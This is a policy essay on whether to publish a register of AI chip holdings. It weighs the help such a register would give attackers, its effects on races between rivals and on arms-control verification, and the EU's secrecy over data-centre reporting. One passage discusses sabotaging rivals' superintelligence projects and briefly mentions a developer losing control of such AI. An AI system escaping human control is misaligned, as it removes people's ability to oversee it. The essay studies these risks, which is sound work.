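At least 27 wartime attacks on data centres had taken place by 17 October 2026, according to an estimate cited in CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centres of at least eight companies in Ukraine since late September, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. On 8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data centre owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in the Russian town of Sasovo. Ukraine hit three Yandex data centres in all that week. Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026) puts the lost capacity at about 115 megawatts, in a market already 150 to 200 megawatts short. The repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

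This is the closest case to an attack on a published chip register, because Yandex had itself published much of what an entry would contain. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the company's blog for the locations of its three supercomputers. All three run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace, and two were in Sasovo. Anyone could therefore have worked out which buildings held scarce hardware. There is no public evidence that Ukrainian planners used the blog, and they had other ways to find a large industrial site. But Russia had 181 data centres in February, according to a figure in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). With so many sites, knowing which ones hold AI chips could help an attacker as much as knowing where they are.

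Yandex hid four data centres on its online maps on the day of the Sasovo strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ*. Anyone who wanted the locations had already had plenty of time to copy them.

In Lithuania, which is at peace, someone also reportedly tried to set fire to a data centre in the capital, Vilnius, on 18 October, allegedly on Russia's orders. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. If so, the attackers chose the building because of whose equipment was inside.

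In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects more attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war. Publishing the register would help attackers more in these conflicts than in open war, because a hired arsonist relies more on freely available records than an army does.

### How useful attackers find public records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies took maps and other geographical data off their websites in case terrorists used them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked RAND, a research organisation, to assess the risk. RAND announced the results of the study, *Mapping the Risks*, in *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004).

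The researchers first worked out what attackers would need to know by imagining attacks on a range of American targets. They then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and identified 465 federal programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographical information. From these they chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to reveal something sensitive about places such as power plants, dams and military bases. They rated how useful each dataset would be to an attacker, and searched more than 300 other sources, including companies, universities and local governments, for the same information.

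In RAND's study, at most 37 of the datasets, or fewer than 6%, looked useful to attackers. Only four of those were also hard to replace from other sources. RAND defined information as critical if the attack couldn't go ahead without it, and none of the datasets met that definition. By the time the study came out, agencies had taken all four offline or put them behind passwords.

RAND explains this result by distinguishing between choosing a target and planning an attack. To choose a target, attackers need to know what it is and roughly where it is, which they can usually learn from many sources. To plan the attack, they may need the building's layout, its weak points and its security routine. Public records rarely contain such details, so attackers tend to get them by watching the site or from people who know how such places work. They can also adapt their plan to missing information, for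 instance by using a bigger bomb if they can't find out where the control room is.

A chip register would mostly contain information for choosing targets, so the study suggests that publishing the sites of well-known data centres would add little risk. It offers less reassurance about the rest of the register, which would include facts not available anywhere else, such as the tenants of smaller clusters. RAND also left out everything the government had already classified or withheld on security grounds, so its sample was safer than government data as a whole.

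RAND made an exception for records that reveal a hidden choke point, such as a vulnerable junction in the power grid. A chip register could reveal one. Suppose a developer rents chips in ten buildings but has 80% of its compute in one of them. Outsiders may know about all ten without realising that losing that one would nearly shut the developer down. RAND also warned that harmless pieces of information can become useful to an attacker when combined, but it didn't study the effect. Each entry in a chip register would combine an owner, a number of chips, a tenant and perhaps a site.

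Labels can help attackers even when everyone can see the building. *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026) quotes an investigation by the open-source research group Bellingcat. After reports that Iran had used Russian satellite images to locate American forces, Bellingcat found that public maps also labelled headquarters, living quarters and fuel points on American bases in the Middle East. A register entry would similarly label a data centre with what is inside and who uses it.

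### What burglars did with a list of gun owners

In *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, Acquisti and Tucker (2022) studied whether criminals change their targets when somebody publishes who owns what. In December 2008, a newspaper in Memphis, Tennessee, published a searchable online database with the names, ages and zip codes of people who had permits to carry handguns.

At first the database got about five page views a day. In February 2009, after a deadly shooting outside a local shopping centre, a reader posted a link to it in an online discussion. The National Rifle Association began a campaign over it, and the database got 589,697 views that month, according to Acquisti and Tucker's conference slides. Gun-rights groups warned that it would lead burglars to gun owners' homes.

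Law Officer's *Burglaries drop in areas with high gun permits* reports that burglaries fell by 1.7 a week in the zip codes where gun permits were most common and rose by 1.5 a week where they were rarest. Burglars seem to have moved to neighbourhoods where they were less likely to meet an armed owner. But the evidence is indirect and comes from one city during a recession, which may have affected some neighbourhoods more than others.

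Chips, unlike guns, don't endanger a burglar. A gun permit suggests both something to steal and a risk of getting shot, and in Memphis the risk seems to have mattered more to burglars. A register entry for 200 chips at a university suggests $8 million of equipment and perhaps one night guard. Publication might therefore draw thieves towards small holders.

Publication could increase expected losses from theft without increasing the number of attempts. Suppose a gang will make one raid whether or not the register is public, and can carry away 40 chips worth $1.6 million in total. If it picks a famous data centre, its chance of success is 2%, and the expected loss is $32,000. If it uses the register to find a university, its chance is 30%, and the expected loss is $480,000.

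### What each field would add

How much a field helps an attacker depends on its added disclosure, which differs between soldiers, thieves and hackers:

| Field | Armed forces and saboteurs | Thieves | Hackers and spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Little for famous companies; more if a front company conceals a link to an enemy | Little | The names of obscure companies that may have weak defences |
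| Chip count | Which of several known buildings matters most | Which small sites are worth robbing | How much they could gain by breaking in |
| Site | Little for the largest sites, more for small ones | A lot for small sites | Little, unless they want to recruit someone who works there |
| Tenant | Whether a building serves an army or a leading AI developer | Little | Which cloud company to break into to reach a particular developer |
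| Security arrangements | How to get past the defences | Which site is easiest to rob | Which protections they would have to defeat |

Security arrangements would be the most dangerous field to publish, since they are the planning information attackers find hardest to get. But they can be left out of the register, because they aren't needed to identify a chip's owner. An inspector's notes on locks and guards could stay in a separate file.

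Tenants are a harder case because naming them would help honest readers spot hidden use but would also give a hostile state or a hacker new information. The danger falls considerably if the register names the tenant but not the site. For example, the public already knows that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud contract with the US military, so an entry that named the military as a tenant without identifying the building would reveal little more.

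Thieves need to know both where AI chips are and how many are there. They can already find addresses on one public website, which lists more than 12,000 data centres in 179 countries. A register would show which of these hold AI chips and how many. Leaving out the sites of small holders would remove most of this help, but withholding the address of a Google campus would make almost no difference.

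Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends largely on how much publication changes the chance of an attack. The 20,000 chips in the invented Zaragoza entry would cost at least $800 million at $40,000 each. If publishing the site raised the yearly chance of losing them all from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, the expected extra loss would be $80,000 a year. If it doubled the chance, the expected extra loss would be $800,000 a year. Neither figure includes injuries or the cost of lost services, which could be much larger. There is no good estimate of the change in probability, but it is probably close to zero for a large site already on public maps.

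That could change as owners adapt to the attacks. A Russian ministry now recommends putting especially important data centres underground or in bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). A bunker's owner has less to fear from a published address. But Meduza suggests that Yandex may spread its equipment across smaller sites, as the online retailer Wildberries did with its stock after drone strikes on its warehouses. Kommersant reports that Russian customers are also urgently looking for modular and distributed alternatives. Small, scattered sites are much harder to find from above than today's giant ones, so publishing their addresses would help attackers more.

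### Stealing a closed register

Attackers could still read a closed register if they broke into it. In 2015, hackers based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected 22.1 million records. McKernon and colleagues give this as a reason not to collect detailed hardware data. They also mention a nun and two pacifists who got into a facility holding 100 tons of enriched uranium, but that failure of physical security is weak evidence about the safety of a government database.

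The risk of theft adds up over time. If a register has a 3% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Even an old copy would show where most of the buildings are.

This weakens the case for secrecy most when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has the best chance of stealing the register and may be able to find large sites without it. Burglars and arsonists are unlikely to break into a government database, so closing the register would still keep it from them. Even a state would have to spend time and effort on the theft and might get caught.

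Secrecy can also make a breach worse. Owners and officials may include more detail, such as exact room numbers or the names of military tenants, in a register they expect to stay closed. A registrar can limit the damage by not collecting details it doesn't need. The non-profit proposal would allow the registrar not to collect precise locations.

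## The argument that publication tells rivals too much

A government with no plans to attack anyone could still use a public register to see how many chips its competitors hold, and so could an AI company. Either might then develop AI faster and take fewer precautions, or find that it had less to fear than it thought.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

The argument for withholding information from rivals draws heavily on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum *µ* for how good it is at building AI. It chooses a safety effort between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety effort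 is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, every team makes the best choice it can, given what the others are doing.

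If two teams have full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, and each knows only its own capability, each team's best safety effort is half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 would choose a safety effort of 0.8, leaving a 20% risk of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know that the follower has a capability of 1.2. If the leader still chose a safety effort of 0.8, its score would be 0.8. The follower could beat that by cutting its own safety effort to just under 0.4, which would give it nearly a 40% chance of success. With full enmity, the follower would much prefer that to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety effort to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.2. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader still wins, but the risk of disaster has tripled to 60%.

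The effect depends on which capabilities the teams happen to have:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful. Two weak teams are also slightly safer if they know about each other, because each would otherwise have taken large risks. But this knowledge makes close races between strong teams so much more dangerous that the average risk rises by a quarter.

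In this example, teams that didn't know their own capability would take full precautions, and there would be no risk. A register can't change whether companies know their own capability, because they already know how many chips they have.

Even this model doesn't support secrecy in every race, because the result reverses when the teams are less hostile and can gain more by cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

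### Races with an element of luck

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. If one state's score is ahead of the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 98% if *m* is 10.

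In a very decisive race, two states that learn they are close both have a strong reason to cut corners, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains them little even if they are close. The main effect of information is then that a state far behind learns it has little chance of winning, which makes it less likely to gamble. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of about 6. A lead of 0.4 then wins about 92% of the time, so secrecy is safer only when luck has little effect on who wins.

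Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when researchers don't know what will work, and rises as the path becomes clear. They also think that states expecting rapid progress probably believe the race is decisive. In 2023 they cited a survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at all work tasks by 2060, and they warned governments not to give in to hype. AI has since advanced much faster than most experts expected. More governments may now believe that a small lead would settle the race, which would strengthen the case for secrecy.

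In both models, competitors choose their safety efforts once and can't make agreements. That limitation matters a great deal here, because an international chip register would probably be part of an agreement. States could then use what they learned from it to hold each other to limits instead of racing harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

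### Chip counts as a measure of capability

Capability in these models includes everything that helps a team win, such as its researchers and algorithms, while a register would cover only its chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for an AI model and its performance on standard benchmarks. That is good evidence that more compute generally produces better AI models, but a reader can't use it to work out which of two developers with similar numbers of chips is ahead.

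A reader of the register would see how many chips each developer has, but not how good its algorithms are or how it uses the chips. Suppose one developer has 1.2 million H100-equivalents and another has 1 million. The second has better algorithms, which need 30% less compute for the same result, so its chips are worth about 1.43 million of the first developer's, which puts it ahead. But it also uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, while the first uses only 40%. Adjusted for algorithms, the second developer has about 570,000 chips left for research and the first has 720,000, so the first is ahead in research compute.

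Chip counts are therefore much better at revealing wide gaps than at ranking close competitors. Publishing them could still do harm in a close race, because two companies that wrongly believe they are level may cut as many corners as two that really are.

A public register would reveal little new about the best-known competitors, because public estimates already put Chinese companies far behind American ones. Exact figures would matter more for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose estimated ranges overlap.

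Confirming a wide gap between the United States and China might or might not calm the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, conclude that if rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state will leave a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that telling a competitor it is losing will make it more careful.

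### Openness and security in arms control

If states agree to limit their chips, each will want to check that the others comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this need for openness is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the other side would do better by exploiting what it learns than by complying.

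Suppose a state would cheat unless it had at least a 60% chance of getting caught, and that inspections thorough enough to catch 75% of cheats would reveal so much about its defences that its rival would be tempted to attack. Inspections that catch between 60% and 75% of cheats could work. But if inspectors had to visit secret military bases, the temptation to attack might start at 50%, and no arrangement would work.

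Iraq after the Gulf War was in something like the second position. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but proving this would have meant admitting inspectors to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect Saddam, and that American officials mistook the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons.

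The type of weapon matters too. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so inspectors would have had to look much more closely. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how short of supplies it was.

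#### Chip counts

A national total of AI chips doesn't show an attacker where the chips are. It could still expose weakness, as Britain feared, if a state had far fewer chips than its rivals believed. But outsiders already have reasonable estimates for the largest holders, and chips are harder to exhaust in a crisis than ammunition. Sharing a total seems to pose little danger for most states.

But the total catches few cheats until inspectors compare it with what they find in actual buildings.

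#### Sites

The largest data centres take a long time to build and satellites can see them, so rivals could watch most of them without a register. A state that lists them therefore gives away little.

The chips in a small cluster can serve a bank or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma that such technology creates for states, which may want to restrain its military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. Small clusters are also easy to overlook, so both inspectors and attackers would need their addresses more than those of large ones.

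Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous where civilian firms own the sites and there are few other secrets to discover. Iraq's palaces did not meet these conditions, but many AI data centres do, including most of those used for commercial cloud computing. A building where an army rents some of the chips would be an exception.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the design of the others.

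None of this required publication. A state that lets inspectors see its small sites accepts some risk in return for the right to inspect its rival's. Publishing the addresses as well adds to that risk without making the rival's cheating easier to detect.

### Which facts a rival could counter

Some military advantages disappear once a rival knows about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret so that the Soviets wouldn't make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover even part of its advantage, according to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017).

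In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) suggest asking whether a secret capability is unique and how easily a rival could counter it. A state should hide a capability that it couldn't replace and that a rival could easily defeat, but it can reveal one that has substitutes or that a rival would be slow to counter. In 1983, for instance, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviets were lying about how they shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change all their procedures. Green and Long add that revealing a secret capability is more likely to benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry than most earlier research suggested.

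A large stock of AI chips remains useful even when a rival knows its size. The rival can respond by buying more chips of its own, but this costs billions of dollars and depends on the few companies that make them. A state can therefore usually reveal its total without losing much of its advantage.

A public register could expose supply routes to rivals who can block them. If a Chinese developer gets most of its compute through one leasing company in Malaysia, American officials who read this in the register could cut off the leasing company's supply of chips within weeks, even if the arrangement is legal when they read about it. Owners who fear this might stop reporting, as some have withdrawn from public lists after sanctions.

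Companies can counter one another in a similar way. Halden Labs, the invented tenant near Zaragoza, has a lease that ends in March. A competitor that knew this could offer Tarn Leasing 10% more for the same 20,000 chips and leave Halden looking for replacements in the middle of a training run. Competitors could also take a jump in the number of chips a company rents as a sign that a large new model was coming, and they might rush their own.

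A chip owner can reveal some facts about its holdings and keep others secret. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's work, that a navy can show that its missiles would hit distant ships without releasing the technical details. A company or state could likewise reveal its total compute but not its suppliers, leases or buildings.

### What secrecy can cost

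When states can't see what a rival has, they may assume the worst. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4, the United States had 40.

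Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this part of the arms race. It would have had to be credible because Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, and an unchecked Soviet register might have listed hundreds of missiles. But ignorance can't explain the whole build-up, because the United States knew the true Soviet figure in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

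The first atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, but later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The Manhattan Project's leaders, however, continued to take risks after they could see that Germany was losing the race.

A publicly known success can also start a race. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave the American one low priority. He sped up the work after Sputnik launched in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that information can encourage or discourage a race,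 but not how often it does each.

Racing and secrecy may also reinforce each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one state races to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, its opponents become more likely to race too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to make states more secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. If secrecy then leads each side to overestimate the other, the race speeds up again. A verified count of chips could interrupt this cycle, at least where the true count is lower than rivals feared.

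Publishing a state's chip holdings can deter a rival as well as reassure it. A state with ten times as many chips as its nearest competitor might want to publish its total so that the competitor gives up an expensive race it would probably lose. If its lead were only 10%, it might prefer to keep the total secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much harsher form of deterrence. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each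 side can destroy the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of possible actions begins with spying on a developer's messages. The next steps are hidden sabotage, such as making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks on data centres are near the top, although they think states probably wouldn't need them. They think great powers are already in this standoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious, and suggests that such a standoff "may be a default" and that states might end up carrying out sabotage instead of only threatening it.

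A register could make the standoff safer by preventing false alarms. If satellites photograph a new site with room for 300,000 chips, a rival government might suspect a secret superintelligence project. If the register shows that a video-streaming company rents the whole building, and inspectors confirm this, the rival has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to share such information so that they can tell dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They compare this sharing to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory.

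The register would be much less reassuring if the tenant were OpenAI, because it wouldn't show what the chips were being used for. Someone would have to inspect the work itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could eventually do this on site and report only whether the project followed the rules.

The same entry would help the rival choose a target. A state can threaten a project only if it knows which buildings the project depends on, and a register that combined tenants, sites and chip numbers would show this. In the logic of the standoff, that is partly an advantage, because a government has a reason not to begin a project it knows its rivals can find. Hendrycks and colleagues even recommend that states agree not to heavily fortify their data centres.

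But an accurate list could also tempt a state to strike first. Nuclear deterrence works largely because each side expects enough of the other's weapons to survive an attack. If a register showed that 80% of a rival's compute was in three places, a state might hope to cripple the rival's AI in one attack and keep its own. The threat of retaliation by other means might deter it. The danger would be greater in a crisis, when a state might also rely on an out-of-date entry and attack a building its rival had left months earlier.

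How much a register would add depends on what states can already find. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. If so, rivals already have much of the list, and the register would mainly add tenants and chip numbers. But if analysts need some idea of where to look, as the Federation of American Scientists study suggests, a list of sites would help both inspectors and attackers much more.

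### Sharing with rivals and publishing to everyone

Both sides of the sabotage argument, and most of the arms-control examples, concern what governments know about each other. If the United States and China exchanged all their entries in confidence, each could check the other's declarations, be reassured or alarmed by them, and pick targets from them. Publishing the entries afterward would change little between the two governments.

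The objection that publication might speed up the race between states therefore applies to confidential sharing between those states too, so closing the register to the public would not remove the danger. Rivals could also calm each other with accurate counts without publishing them, as long as the governments believe the figures.

A public register would let OpenAI and Google DeepMind see each other's entries, which they would not see under a confidential arrangement between governments unless an official leaked them. The two companies are also closely matched, and in the race models information is most dangerous when rivals are close. It is uncertain whether an exact chip count would make them less careful, since each already has a rough idea of the other's size and watches the AI systems the other releases.

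Voters and investors could read the figures too. A government that was privately content to be second might come under pressure to catch up once newspapers could print a monthly ranking. Published figures could also embarrass a politician who invented a gap to justify more spending, as a verified count of Soviet missiles might have done in the late 1950s.

The clearest difference between a fully public register and a members-only one is that states could read the public one without joining. A members-only register gives governments one reason to join, because they have to reveal their own chips to see anyone else's. If the register were fully public, China could stay out and still read every American entry, while the United States would learn nothing from it about its main rival's chips.

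## Whether owners would still report to a public register

States can stay out of an agreement, and companies in the states that join can fail to report. Opponents of a public register argue that publishing the entries would make both more common, because owners who fear competitors, sanctions or protesters risk more when anyone can read their entries than when only officials can. Suppose a closed register would cover 95% of 20 million AI chips and a public one only 80%. The closed register would miss one million chips and the public one four million, so outside readers would have to find three million unreported chips for the public register to match the closed one.

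### How owners might respond

Tarn Leasing, the hypothetical owner of 20,000 chips near Zaragoza, could refuse to file an entry or report only 12,000 chips. It could also split the chips among ten subsidiaries with unrelated names, each of which truthfully reports 2,000. Or it could join other owners in lobbying for a law that keeps every entry confidential.

A registrar can spot an owner's refusal to report if the manufacturer has reported the sale, but usually has to inspect the building to discover an understated count. If Tarn registers its chips through subsidiaries, inspectors will still find every chip where it should be, and readers will miss only that the ten entries are connected. Lobbying can close the register to the public without making it less accurate. Refusal and under-reporting do the most damage because they mislead officials as well as the public.

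### The EU's data-centre database

The EU already runs something fairly close to a chip register. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive told member states to make data centres publish information about their energy use, except for trade secrets, and created a European database to publish totals.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what operators must send to the database each year. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 230 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Operators must name the site's owner and operator, give its municipality, and report its energy use, water use and waste heat. They must also report its server and storage capacity and how much data goes in and out.

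An entry therefore covers the owner, the location and the amount of computing, but the measure of computing works poorly for AI chips. Operators add up their servers' scores on a standard test, SERT. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that this test doesn't capture the performance of accelerators, which include AI chips. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants, later listed the same weakness as a possible cause of unreliable data.

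The European Commission's December 2023 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), already limited publication to totals for each country and for the EU, but it didn't cover freedom-of-information requests for a single site's figures. DIGITALEUROPE worried that competitors and campaign groups would make such requests. It proposed a new paragraph under which officials "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators" that operators sent in, and which classed this information as commercially confidential under the EU's two laws on access to documents and environmental information.

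Microsoft proposed the same text, and the final regulation of March 2024 contains a nearly identical paragraph. Schmidt and Joyner revealed the match in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (April 2026). They also obtained an email in which a senior Commission figure reminded national authorities of their duty to keep each site's data confidential.

The Commission denied copying from lobbyists, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026), and told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is partly true, since the draft already limited publication to totals. The Commission also rejected DIGITALEUROPE's requests to remove the data-traffic figures and to erase each site's data within two years. The wording clearly came from the lobbyists, but this doesn't prove that they changed the Commission's mind. Barristers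 writing in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* looked for a detailed official explanation of the paragraph and couldn't find one.

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission internally feared operators would stop reporting if it published each site's information, even though the law requires them to report.

### How many sites reported under secrecy

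Most operators didn't report even with this protection. Schmidt and Joyner put the share of eligible sites that had reported at 36%, or about 770. The consultants' study, which used data up to June 2025, has almost the same figure and breaks it down by country. These are some of the countries with the most data centres:

| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
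| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The percentages are rough. No government could tell the consultants how many data centres it had, so they relied partly on a commercial website where operators submit their own listings. Only 608 of the 770 sites were definitely above the 500-kilowatt threshold, and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 were above it.

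The same confidentiality clause applied in every country, so it can't explain why Germany did ten times as well as Sweden. National rules and administration probably mattered more. Germany has its own energy-efficiency law, which requires data centres of 300 kilowatts or more to report. Germany may also protect secrecy less than the EU does. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* describes technology companies lobbying Germany to follow the EU in treating each site's data as a business secret.

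The consultants mostly blame practical problems for the missing reports. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data. Many data centres rent space to customers who install their own servers, and the operator may not know what those servers do or may have promised not to disclose it. Three-quarters of the 71 people who rated the reporting scheme at a workshop found it difficult or fairly difficult.

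However, according to *Final action on EED rating/label expected on June 10, 2026* (Dietrich, 2026), many operators left out some or all of the required data because they considered it confidential, even though the law already barred officials from releasing it.

The reports that did arrive weren't always accurate. After checking for implausible values, the consultants considered about 77% of the reporting sites reliable. Some sites reported almost no computer power, and others reported more than their floor space could plausibly hold. These errors could be deliberate but look more like confusion over units.

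Secrecy was clearly not enough to make operators report. But the figures don't show whether an even smaller share would have reported if the Commission had published each site's data. The Commission would have needed to publish the data in some countries and keep it secret in others to find out.

### The legal challenge and the new labels

In May 2026, thirty-five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They cited ten legal scholars who thought the clause could breach EU transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

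The convention lets governments protect commercial secrets, but they have to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest, and the EU's highest court has ruled that officials must do this for each request. Landmark Chambers therefore thinks a blanket rule against disclosure is hard to defend. This argument would help the public see a data centre's water and energy use, but it wouldn't obviously extend to a list of who owns which chips.

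In *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists at Lighthouse Reports explain that they asked all 27 member states for the full data and the Commission for a sample. On 30 September they announced a complaint to the committee that oversees the convention, in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026).

Nine days earlier, the Commission had proposed a public rating scheme for data centres (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft that would give each site a public label with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The first labels would appear by 15 August 2027. Draft annexes that the European Commission (2026) released in the spring would also put the site's name, operator and location on the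 label. The law firm Philip Lee explains that everything not shown on the label would stay confidential.

Lighthouse Reports objects that the grades hide how much energy and water each site uses. The energy grade depends on a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 11.5 gigawatt-hours a year, 10 of them for computing, scores 1.15 and would get an A. A site that uses a hundred times as much electricity, with the same share going to computing, would get the same grade.

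For a chip register, the label would be an odd compromise. It would show the operator and location, which could help an attacker find a small site, but leave out the quantities that researchers and neighbours most want to know.

The labels may also show whether publication discourages reporting. If the share of sites that report falls after August 2027, the Commission's fear will look more reasonable. But the share could also rise. Linklaters expects the labels to affect access to green finance and public contracts, so an operator without one could lose business. On the other hand, Dietrich warns that operators who report in full would face public scrutiny while those who withhold data escape it.

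### China and the TOP500 list

Computer scientists in Germany and the United States have published TOP500, a list of the world's fastest known supercomputers, twice a year since 1993. Owners take part voluntarily by running a standard speed test and sending in the result. An entry typically gives the machine's owner, location, manufacturer and processors.

China had 37 machines on the list in mid-2015 and almost 230 by late 2019, nearly half the total. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 until 2018. By November 2024 China had 63 machines on the list, and no new ones had joined that year.

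Between those dates, the United States restricted exports to much of China's supercomputing industry. It put four Chinese supercomputing bodies on its trade blacklist in 2015, five more in June 2019 and seven in April 2021. In October 2022 it added broad controls on advanced chips and on parts for Chinese supercomputers. An owner who submits a new machine tells American officials where it is and what it contains, and they may then act against its suppliers.

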